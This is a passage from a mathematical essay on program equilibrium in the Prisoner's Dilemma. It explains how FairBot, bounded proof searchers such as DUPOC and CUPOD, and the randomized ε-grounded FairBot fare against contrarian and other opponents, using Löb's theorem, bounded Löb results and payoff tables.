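2. If a proof of φ exists, the search eventually reaches it and FairBot returns C. So if φ is provable, φ is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on FairBot's code and on how the search works, which PA can verify. PA therefore proves □φ → φ.
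4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. A proof of φ therefore exists. Both copies find it and cooperate.

The copying program gets stuck because it has to run its opponent to the end. A proof doesn't have to follow the opponent's computation step by step. The proof of φ is a finite argument about what FairBot's code does if a certain proof exists, so there is no infinite regress.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. They also give a version of the proof for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, so PA proves □B → A. Likewise, PA proves □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part, so both programs would cooperate. PA therefore proves that if "A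 and B" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".

This removes CliqueBot's problem with comments. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues add that the two can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common for the argument above to work.

FairBot and the copying program cooperate with each other, though the copying program does not cooperate with itself. Let φ now be "the copying program returns C on FairBot's source code". If φ is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the copying program, which runs FairBot and returns the same output, cooperates too. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable, and both programs cooperate.

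The table gives the outcomes for both programs. An asterisk means that at least one of the two players defects by running forever.

| Opponent | Copying program | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| DefectBot | both defect | both defect* |
| K, the general contrarian | both defect* | both defect* |
| Copying program | both defect* | both cooperate |
| FairBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |

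K fails against FairBot because K returns C only after its opponent has returned D, which FairBot never does. K therefore never cooperates with FairBot, so no sound proof that it does can exist. FairBot searches for such a proof forever, and K also runs forever because it needs FairBot's output before it can return the opposite.

Löb's theorem can be used to prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues remark that both outcomes seem consistent for two FairBots, and that the kind of proof FairBot acts on determines which one occurs. Suppose instead that running forever counted as cooperation, and that a program searched without limit for a proof that its opponent returns D, returning D if it found one. The same five steps, with C and D exchanged, would show that this program defects against its own copy.

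### The price of waiting forever

FairBot succeeds against every opponent, but nobody watching a match can tell, in general, when to stop waiting. If FairBot hasn't answered after a billion steps, it may be about to find a proof, or it may go on searching forever. The convention that silence counts as defection determines the payoffs, but there may never be a time when anyone could award them. Howard's requirement that every program eventually stop would exclude both FairBot and the copying program.

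An observer could sometimes avoid the wait by proving that FairBot will never answer. This is easy for us when the opponent is DefectBot. DefectBot returns D and PA proves only true statements, so there is no proof in PA that DefectBot returns C. But this argument assumes that PA is sound, and PA can't prove its own soundness or even its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues note that PA can't prove that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, but PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent can.

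A similar point came up in the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, an early forum post by cousin_it on cooperation through proofs. The post's program cooperates if it finds a proof that it will take the same action as its opponent. A reader suspected that the program would contradict itself against an opponent that always defects, because it could prove that it defects too. That would prove that the actions match, so the program would have to cooperate. Cousin_it replied that the proof assumes the program's proof checker is correct. People can use that assumption when reasoning about the program, but the program's own formal system can't prove it.

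A stronger formal system would help with only some opponents. If a sound system could prove, for every opponent that never cooperates with FairBot, that the opponent never cooperates, then searching the system's proofs would confirm every such case. No procedure can do that, as shown above. So for every sound system, there are some opponents against which FairBot runs forever and the system can't prove that it does.

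The other option is a deadline, which could allow more time for longer or more complicated opponents, but no computable deadline is long enough for all of them. Suppose a total program could compute, for every X, a number of steps by which FairBot would have found any proof it was ever going to find. We could then run FairBot on X for that many steps and know whether X cooperates with FairBot. By Rice's theorem, no total program can decide this for every X.

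A designer can still write a deadline into FairBot and have it return D when time runs out. The new program always halts, so it defects against some program that cooperates with everybody, as the length-limited proof search of the previous section does. Löb's theorem no longer guarantees that the program cooperates with its own copy, because the theorem places no limit on the length of proofs. But Critch (2016) proved a version for searches with a limit in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

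## Proof search with a limit, and the cooperators it turns away

FairBot with a limit on its proof search still cooperates with its own copies when the limit is high enough, and no opponent can exploit it. But because it always halts, it cannot cooperate with exactly the programs that cooperate with it, so it must defect against at least one program that cooperates with it.

### Two searches that stop

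Critch and colleagues define two programs with such a limit. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the same program with cooperation and defection exchanged.

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    me = DUPOC(k)'s own source code
    for each text p of at most k symbols:
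        if p is a proof of "opponent returns C on me": return C
    return D

CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    me = CUPOD(k)'s own source code
    for each text p of at most k symbols:
        if p is a proof of "opponent returns D on me": return D
    return C
```

Only finitely many texts have at most k symbols, and each takes finite time to check, so both programs are total. But they are too slow to be practical. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 2^k such texts, and if k is a billion, 2^k has about 300 million digits. Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real theorem provers, which use heuristics to find proofs faster.

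The limit can decide the outcome even against the simplest opponents. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 symbols. With a limit of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. DUPOC(10) defects against CooperateBot because 10 symbols are also too few for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

If the proof system is sound, the two programs make opposite errors. DUPOC(k) returns C only after finding a proof that its opponent returns C, so it has no exploiters at any k, and its only errors are missed cooperators. CUPOD(k) returns D only after finding a proof that its opponent returns D, so it never misses a cooperator but may cooperate with exploiters.

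### Löb's theorem with a limit

Löb's theorem doesn't say how long a proof is, and DUPOC(k) can't use one of more than k symbols. The version that Critch proved keeps track of length. In a slightly simplified form it says the following:

Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, that if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true. Then there is a threshold such that, for every k above it, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

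The words "for all k at once" are essential, because the assumption is satisfied for any single k. PA can check each of the finitely many texts of at most k symbols. If one of them proves φ(k), then PA proves φ(k). If none does, PA can prove that none does. Either way, PA proves "if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k)", even if φ(k) is false. A single proof that covers every k can't rely on this check, because there are infinitely many cases.

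The theorem works because a general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k, and a billion takes 30 binary digits. As k grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

Critch's argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, with a second, much smaller limit g(k), such as the square of the number of digits in k.

1. For each k, let Ψ(k) be a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then φ(k)".
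2. Suppose Ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols. A second, somewhat longer proof can verify that the first one exists. Together they give a proof of φ(k), and for large k this proof still has fewer than k symbols.
3. By the assumption of the theorem, φ(k) is then true. So for every large k, if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, φ(k) is true. This is exactly what Ψ(k) says.
4. Steps 1 to 3 make up a single proof of Ψ(k) for all large k. Its length is fixed, so for a particular k it needs only a constant number of symbols plus a multiple of the number of digits in k. For large k, this is less than g(k).
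5. Ψ(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and by step 3 φ(k) is true. This reasoning is also a single proof for all large k, so the proof of φ(k) fits within k symbols.

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let φ(k) be the sentence "DUPOC(k) returns C when given DUPOC(k)'s source code". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and DUPOC(k) returns C. This follows from the code in the same way for every k, so the theorem's assumption holds. For every k above the threshold, both copies find a proof and cooperate.

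The same argument makes CUPOD(k) defect against its own copy when k is large, even though it cooperates by default. The sentence "CUPOD(k) returns D on its own source code" is also true if a short enough proof of it exists. This mutual defection does not break the rule.

Critch also showed that the two programs don't have to be identical or have the same limit. His theorem covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates. The maximum proof length is a base limit plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's source code. If both base limits are above some threshold, the two programs cooperate. With efficient proof checking, the allowance only has to grow slightly faster than the opponent's length.

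Nobody has calculated the threshold for an actual proof system. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak system and two specific programs, then tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate. He writes that a formula with explicit constants would show how large a limit the programs need, whereas the current argument shows only that cooperation is possible.

The existence of the threshold is better established. Critch assumed that a system can verify its own proofs without making them much longer, and estimated that the length of the verifying proof would be about proportional to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for a specific system, PA with two added symbols for the actions, in which the length of the verifying proof grows at most as the 16th power of the original length. That bound is enough because step 2 verifies only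 very short proofs. They wrote the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and 96,000 of their 159,000 lines were for this bound.

### Cooperators with long source code

DUPOC(k) only partly solves CliqueBot's problem with comments. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence "opponent returns C on me" has to name the opponent. Only finitely many sentences have at most k symbols, so DUPOC(k) cooperates with only finitely many programs.

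CooperateBot has infinitely many variants that differ only in instructions that never run. All of them cooperate with everybody, but DUPOC(k) defects against all but finitely many of them. Critch's allowance for the opponent's length helps by extending the search for longer opponents.

Slow opponents are less of a problem than long ones. Suppose a program counts to 10^100 and then cooperates. The N-step copier would need more than 10^100 steps to detect this. But a proof can show by induction that counting to any number ends, and then apply this to 10^100, which has only 101 decimal digits. The proof is short even though the computation is enormous, so DUPOC(k) cooperates with this program for quite modest values of k.

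### The contrarian of a limited search

Raising the limit k can't stop DUPOC(k) from turning away some programs that cooperate with it, because DUPOC(k) still halts on every input. Let K_k be the bespoke contrarian of DUPOC(k). Whoever its opponent is, K_k runs DUPOC(k) on K_k's own source code and returns the opposite action.

1. Suppose DUPOC(k) cooperates with K_k. It has then found a proof that K_k cooperates, and since the proof system is sound, K_k does cooperate.
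2. But K_k does the opposite of DUPOC(k), so it defects. This is a contradiction, so DUPOC(k) must defect.
3. K_k runs DUPOC(k), gets D, and cooperates with everybody.

The sentence "K_k cooperates with DUPOC(k)" is therefore true. It has a proof, since K_k halts and we can write out its computation. But no proof of the sentence has k symbols or fewer, because DUPOC(k) would have found such a proof and cooperated. The written-out computation is far longer than k symbols, as it contains DUPOC(k)'s entire unsuccessful search.

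DUPOC(k) can't use the three steps above as a much shorter proof, even if k is a billion and they would take up only a tiny fraction of the limit. The steps assume that the proof system is sound, and the system can't prove its own soundness.

A higher limit helps against K_k. Since K_k cooperates with everybody, DUPOC(m) can find a proof that K_k cooperates with it if m is large enough, and it then cooperates with K_k. But DUPOC(m) defects against its own contrarian, K_m, which also cooperates with everybody. The same problem occurs at every higher limit.

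FairBot without a limit cooperates with every one of these contrarians, because each of them halts and returns C.

### A missed cooperator in the idealized logic

A similar gap appears even without a limit on proofs if a failed search can determine an action. Barasz and colleagues study this case with FairBot, which is a formula of arithmetic rather than a running program and defects when no proof exists.

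The endless search follows the rule against every program, but this setting also allows opponents that aren't programs and can cooperate because no proof exists. Let N be the agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with N. The match between FairBot and N goes as follows.

1. Suppose FairBot cooperates with N. Then there is a PA proof that N cooperates with FairBot.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with N.
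3. By its definition, N then defects. But PA is sound and has proved that N cooperates. This is a contradiction, so FairBot must defect.
4. Since FairBot defects and PA proves only true statements, PA doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates. N therefore cooperates.

N cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot doesn't cooperate with N because PA can't prove that N cooperates. Such a proof would have to show that PA does not prove a certain sentence. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the proof would also show that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

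Any FairBot that searches for proofs in a stronger sound system still fails to cooperate with N, even though N cooperates with it. If FairBot found a proof in that system that N cooperates, PA could verify that the proof follows the system's rules, even without accepting its axioms. PA would then prove that FairBot cooperates, so N would defect. The stronger system would therefore have proved a false statement, which a sound system can't do.

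N cooperates here because it is defined to do so when no proof exists, whereas the general contrarian K runs forever against the endless search.

Barasz and colleagues describe another family of opponents, WaitFairBot, which are difficult because their cooperation depends on strong assumptions. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. WaitFairBot_n cooperates if PA+n is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot_n.

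Assuming that these systems are consistent, the consistency condition doesn't change what WaitFairBot_n does, but it makes WaitFairBot_n's cooperation harder to prove, because PA+n can't prove its own consistency. FairBot uses only PA, so it never finds a proof that WaitFairBot_n cooperates, and it defects. PA+n then can't prove that FairBot cooperates, since this is false, so WaitFairBot_n defects too.

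According to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_n once n is large enough. They omit the proof because of its length but outline it in a footnote. WaitFairBot doesn't break the rule for FairBot, because both players defect. But each gets a payoff of 1, even though both are designed to cooperate with a cooperative opponent.

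### What it costs to prove that a search failed

For programs with a limit, the length of a proof of failure matters. A successful search is easy to confirm, because the proof it found is the evidence. A proof that a search failed has to rule out every text up to the limit. PA can always prove a failure by checking each text, but DUPOC(k) can use that result only if the whole proof fits within k symbols.

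Duclaux and colleagues show with a program called AntiBot that this isn't always possible. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects.

1. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. A sound system has no such proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and it defects against its copy.
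3. Suppose every failed search of this length had a proof, also of at most k symbols, of the action that the program takes as a result. For AntiBot, this would be a proof that it defects against its copy.
4. But this is the proof AntiBot was looking for, so its search would have succeeded, which contradicts step 2.

Proving that a search failed can take more symbols than the search's limit. Barasz and colleagues can move from PA to PA+1 when an agent has to reason about a failed search in PA. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program with a limit has no comparable step and can only use a higher limit.

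The AntiBot example doesn't show how much longer the proof has to be in other cases. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k). CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CUPOD(k)'s, and defects if it finds one.

When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC(k), the two codes differ, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DUPOC(k) should cooperate in return, but it first needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same length limit, fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC(k) defects against a program that cooperates with it.

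The question is closely tied to an open problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. For each n, a sound system can prove this by checking finitely many texts. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0, but it is unknown whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that about n symbols are enough if DUPOC(k) can find its proof about CupodTrollBot for all large k.

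The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot is written. A program that compared the two texts symbol by symbol would take the same actions as CupodTrollBot when k is large. DUPOC(k) could find a short proof that the comparison ends with a mismatch, so it would cooperate with that program. Proof search is less sensitive to details of the opponent's code than CliqueBot is, but when the search is limited, its result still depends on how hard the code is to analyse.

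### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues included the outcome of DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) in their list of open problems. DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove that CUPOD(k) cooperates, while CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it can prove that DUPOC(k) defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their system by swapping C and D in proofs, just as they swap them in a program to form its transpose.

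The proof system has a separate symbol for each action. The axioms make one symbol equal to 0 and the other equal to 1, but don't specify which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. CUPOD(k) is the transpose of DUPOC(k), and the outcome follows in four steps.

1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof of "CUPOD(k) returns C on DUPOC(k)". Exchanging the actions turns this sentence into "DUPOC(k) returns D on CUPOD(k)", which is the sentence that CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
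2. Each proof of one sentence corresponds to a proof of the other with the same length. The two searches therefore both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. But DUPOC(k) would have found a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, which a sound system can't contain.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, for every k.

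When DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), neither can prove what the other will do, so each takes its default action. DUPOC(k) defects and gets 4, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0. DUPOC(k) has therefore missed a cooperator, and CUPOD(k) has cooperated with an exploiter.

The proof depends on treating the two actions alike. If a system always represents C by 0 and D by 1, swapping the numbers in a proof could make it invalid. Even if the swapped sentence has a proof, that proof might be longer. The result for the system of Duclaux and colleagues therefore may not hold for every other system.

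### Results against eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs play against one another and against copies of themselves. The table gives the results for DUPOC and CUPOD when both have the same large limit. In each pair of letters, the opponent's action comes second. Bold marks a broken rule.

| Opponent | How it chooses | DUPOC's match | CUPOD's match |
|---|---|---|---|
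| CooperateBot | always cooperates | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | always defects | D, D | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | does what its opponent does against CooperateBot | C, C | C, C |
| DBot | does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot | **D, C** † | C, C |
| OBot | cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| EBot | defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a copying program | **D, C** † | C, C |
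| DUPOC | searches for a proof of cooperation | C, C | **C, D** |
| CUPOD | searches for a proof of defection | **D, C** | D, D |

DUPOC takes the same action as its opponent in five of the eight matches. In the other three, it defects against a program that cooperates with it. No program exploits DUPOC. CUPOD takes the same action as its opponent in seven matches, and only DUPOC exploits it.

The two results marked † depend on a convention because they involve the open problem about proof length. DBot runs DUPOC against DefectBot. DUPOC defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove within its limit that its own search against DefectBot fails. The same difficulty arises with EBot, which also checks what DUPOC does against DefectBot.

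TitForTatBot does not cause this problem because it runs DUPOC against CooperateBot, where DUPOC's search succeeds. DUPOC can confirm this success with a short proof, so it cooperates with TitForTatBot.

Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that the proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. They also repeat the analysis assuming that the proofs do fit. DUPOC then finds the proofs about DBot and EBot, and all three programs cooperate in those matches. This brings DUPOC into agreement with its opponents in seven of the eight matches, the same number as CUPOD. Its match against CUPOD still breaks the rule, because the result of that match is the same for every limit.

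The next table shows the error counts for all eight programs under the main convention and each program's total payoff over its eight matches, using the same payoff values as before.

| Program | Matches that keep the rule | Missed cooperators | Exploiters | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 5 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| TitForTatBot | 5 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| OBot | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
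| CUPOD | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| EBot | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| DBot | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

CUPOD keeps the rule most often but earns 8 fewer points in total than DUPOC. DUPOC earns 1 more point than CUPOD against each of DBot and EBot, and 3 more against each of DUPOC and CUPOD. The two programs earn the same in the other four matches.

Under the opposite assumption about proof length, DUPOC's total falls to 21, the same as TitForTatBot's. This is because it now identifies DBot and EBot as cooperators and cooperates with them, so it scores 3 against each instead of 4.

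The counts also depend heavily on which opponents are in the set. DefectBot keeps the rule in six of its eight matches, one more than DUPOC under the main convention, because six of the eight programs defect against it. The set includes both DUPOC and CUPOD, and because each is the other's transpose, both break the rule when they play each other. The set doesn't include the bespoke contrarian of either program.

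## Simulating the opponent with a small chance of cooperating outright

The proof that every total program breaks the rule doesn't cover programs that make random choices. Random choices can also keep the copying program from running forever against its own copy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a version that occasionally cooperates without running anything. This program, the ε-grounded FairBot, uses a fixed probability ε, such as 0.1:

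```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    me = ε-grounded FairBot's own source code
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run opponent on me and return its answer
```

The program makes a new random draw every time it runs, whether in the match itself or inside a simulation.

### Why two copies stop and cooperate

Suppose two copies with ε = 0.1 play each other.

1. The copy in the match cooperates at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs the other copy.
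2. The simulated copy makes its own draw. It returns C with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts another simulation inside its own.
3. The chain is still going after n draws with probability 0.9^n. After 50 draws this is about half of one percent, and it approaches 0 as n grows. The chain therefore ends with probability 1.
4. The innermost copy returns C. The copy that ran it returns the same action, and so on back to the match, where the player cooperates.

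The two players run separate chains, usually of different lengths, but both end in C. A chain would run forever only if every draw failed, which has probability zero.

A chain takes 1/ε draws on average, and all but the first happen inside simulations. The expected number of simulations is therefore (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 when ε is 0.1.

The program never compares source code, so the two programs can differ in their comments or programming language. The players can also choose different values of ε. One player can choose 0, which gives the plain copying program, because the other player's random draws are enough to end the chain of simulations. Oesterheld also proved that the program cooperates with proof-based programs such as DUPOC.

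Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and running the opponent corresponds to looking back one round, although the real match happens only once.

Filan (2026) interviews Oesterheld in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* and objects that the repeated simulation seems wasteful. A smaller ε means a longer chain of simulations, but the chain always just returns the C at its end. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could recognize this pattern and return C without running the simulations.

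### How large ε can be

The outright cooperation lets DefectBot exploit the ε-grounded FairBot. DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε. A player who cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot gets 3, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, which means ε ≤ 2/3.

| ε | Expected simulations against a copy | DefectBot's payoff | Program's payoff against DefectBot |
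|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

A designer who wants to lose little to defectors has to accept longer chains.

A player could also submit a program that cooperates only some of the time. Suppose an opponent X halts with probability 1 against the ε-grounded FairBot and cooperates with probability r. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated run of X, so it cooperates with probability

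ε + (1 − ε)r.

In the payoff table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. X's expected payoff is therefore 1, plus 3 times the probability that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, minus r, which equals 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)r. If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with r, so X does best by always cooperating. At ε = 2/3 the payoff is the same for every r, so two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium for any ε above 0 and up to and including 2/3.

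### Matching probabilities instead of actions

The same formula shows how close the program comes to the rule. Its probability of cooperating exceeds X's by ε(1 − r), which is between 0 and ε. The ε-grounded FairBot is therefore certain to cooperate if X is, but it also cooperates with probability ε if X is certain to defect. A designer can make the two probabilities as close as desired by choosing a small enough ε.

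However, the rule is about actions, and equal probabilities don't guarantee equal actions. Suppose X tosses a fair coin. With ε = 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.55. It copies a simulated toss, which is independent of the toss X makes in the match, so the two players take different actions half the time. Below, the mismatch is the probability that exactly one of the two players cooperates. When a deterministic program breaks the rule against a deterministic opponent, the mismatch is 1.

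### The contrarian gets a mixed outcome

Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the general contrarian K halts with probability 1, because every simulated FairBot has a chance of ending the chain.

Let g be the probability that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with K. K reverses a run of that program, so K cooperates with probability 1 − g. Putting this in place of r in the formula gives

g = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − g), so g = 1/(2 − ε).

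With ε = 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.526 and K with probability 0.474. The difference is 0.053, within the limit of 0.1. Two actions can't be equal and opposite, but two probabilities can be equal and add up to 1 if both are one half, which these nearly are.

The expected payoffs are 1.89 for the ε-grounded FairBot and 2.11 for K, well below the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation. The players' draws are independent, so both cooperate about 25% of the time and both defect about 25% of the time. Only the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates in about 28% of matches, and only K cooperates in the remaining 22%, so the mismatch is almost exactly one half.

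### Opponents that keep the program running

If an opponent never halts, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs forever too. If running forever counts as defection, its probability of cooperating is still within ε of the opponent's.

The program can run forever even against a friendly opponent. Suppose a cautious program runs its opponent twice and cooperates if both runs return C. With ε = 0.1, each ε-grounded FairBot runs the cautious program with probability 0.9, and each cautious program runs the ε-grounded FairBot twice. Each run of the ε-grounded FairBot therefore leads to 1.8 more on average, and because this is greater than 1, the simulations may never end.

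Let f be the probability that the ε-grounded FairBot halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both runs inside the cautious program halt, so f = ε + (1 − ε)f². *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses this equation for a three-player game in which each program simulates both others. For ε below one half, the halting probability is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot halts in one match out of nine and the cautious program in one out of 81, although both would cooperate if their simulations ended.

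### A deadline brings back a large error

A designer could make the program always halt by letting it run its opponent for at most N steps and defect if time runs out. If N steps are enough for 50 nested simulations and ε is 0.1, this version defects against its own copy only about 0.5% of the time, whereas the N-step copier from the first section always defects against its own copy.

But every total program has an opponent with a mismatch of at least one half, even if the program makes random choices. Let U be a program that always halts, whatever it draws, and suppose each draw has finitely many possible results, like a random digit. The opponent contains U's code and works as follows.

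1. It rebuilds its own text and runs U on it once for every sequence of draws that U could make. The number of sequences is finite. This follows from König's lemma, which says that a branching tree is finite if each point has finitely many branches and every path ends.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the sequences on which U returns C. The sum, p, is the exact probability that U cooperates with it.
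3. It defects if p is at least one half and otherwise cooperates.

The mismatch is p if the opponent defects, which is at least one half, and 1 − p if it cooperates, which is more than one half. Like the bespoke contrarian K_U, this opponent takes the same action against every program. If U is deterministic, p is 0 or 1 and the opponent is a version of K_U.

When U is the ε-grounded FairBot with a deadline, the opponent's calculation includes simulating U as it runs the opponent for N steps, so the opponent takes longer than N steps. Unless U cooperates outright, it runs out of time and defects, so p is 0.1. The opponent then cooperates with everybody, including U, but U defects against it 90% of the time.

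No better bound is possible for total programs in general, because a program that ignores its opponent and tosses a fair coin has a mismatch of exactly one half against every opponent whose draws are independent of the toss. Randomness can therefore reduce the worst mismatch from 1 to one half, but a program that does this by tossing a coin does not reward cooperation.

Letting U halt with probability 1 on every input, instead of with certainty, helps U little. The opponent can work through U's possible random draws until the completed runs have a total probability of at least 0.99, then do the opposite of whichever action is more likely among them. The two actions then differ with probability at least 0.495, and checking more draws brings this lower bound as close to one half as desired.

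The ε-grounded FairBot without a deadline avoids this result only because it can run forever. To calculate the bot's probability of cooperating, the opponent would have to simulate a run in which the bot runs the opponent, which starts the same calculation again. The opponent never finishes, and the bot finishes only when it cooperates outright.

### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues found a way to run several simulations without them multiplying forever. Every program receives a shared list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a private list of its own. Each program finds the first number below ε on the shared list. If that number is at the start of the list, the program acts without running anything. Otherwise, it runs the other programs, and itself, with one or more numbers removed from the start of the list.

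Since all the simulations use the same list, they all stop at the same number. The amount of numbers before that one is like the number of earlier rounds in a repeated game. A program can base its move on all of these rounds, while the original ε-grounded FairBot uses only one previous move. With small ε, the expected running time is infinite because programs repeat the same simulations. It becomes finite if they store and reuse the results.

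Cooper and colleagues prove that when these programs share random numbers, any payoffs the players could reach together can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. This holds for any number of players.

Some games need the shared list. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

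Suppose the programs have no shared list, and Pirate 1 uses private random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. The other two run separate simulations, so each detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. The probability that both hire the lawyer is therefore at most 9/16, and one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Even at these maximum rates, Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, which is more than 10. If the other two punished Pirate 1 by defecting instead, it would still get about 10.66.

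Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared numbers, no other programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can secure full cooperation among the pirates, provided the programs don't punish defection by running forever. A pirate can defect only when its own chain of simulations reaches a certain depth, and the others notice only if their chains go deeper. To deter Pirate 1, Pirate 2's chain must be deep enough at least three quarters of the time. Deterring Pirate 2 then requires Pirate 1's chain to go deeper still at least three quarters of the time, and so on without end.

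The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need shared random numbers with the payoff table used here, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. For games of this form, Cooper and colleagues prove that private random numbers are enough to support any payoffs that independently acting players can reach, again provided that each player gets more than the others can hold them down to.

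Shared random numbers make it harder for a program to cooperate with exactly the programs that cooperate with it, because an opponent can use them to reproduce the program's actual move. Suppose a program plays tit for tat with the shared list. It cooperates if the first number is below ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent on the rest of the list and copies the result. A contrarian opponent runs this program on the full list and does the opposite. Because the program draws no random numbers of its own, the simulation gives the same action the program takes in the match.

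| Numbers before the first one below ε | Probability with ε = 0.1 | Tit-for-tat program | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | C | D |
| 1 | 0.09 | D | C |
| 2 | 0.081 | C | D |
| 3 | 0.0729 | D | C |

The pattern continues. As with private draws, the program cooperates with probability 0.526 and the contrarian with probability 0.474, and their expected payoffs are 1.89 and 2.11. But the two players now take opposite actions in every match that halts, so the mismatch is 1.

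## Restricting which opponents count

Random choices make the worst error smaller but can't remove it. To make the rule achievable, we can instead require U to follow it against only some of the programs the game allows. U may do anything against the rest.

### Finite lists

Limiting the rule to a short list of opponents doesn't guarantee that a total program can follow it. If the list contains only the general contrarian K, every total program breaks the rule, because K does the opposite of every total program it plays.

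U can handle a finite list of constant programs, which take the same action against everybody, by storing each program's text with the right reply. The list has to be finite because every total program fails against some constant program, its bespoke contrarian K_U.

The programs on the list don't have to be constant, as long as they are total:

```
U(opponent):
    me = U's own source code
    if opponent is on the list: run opponent on me and return its answer
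    else: return D
```

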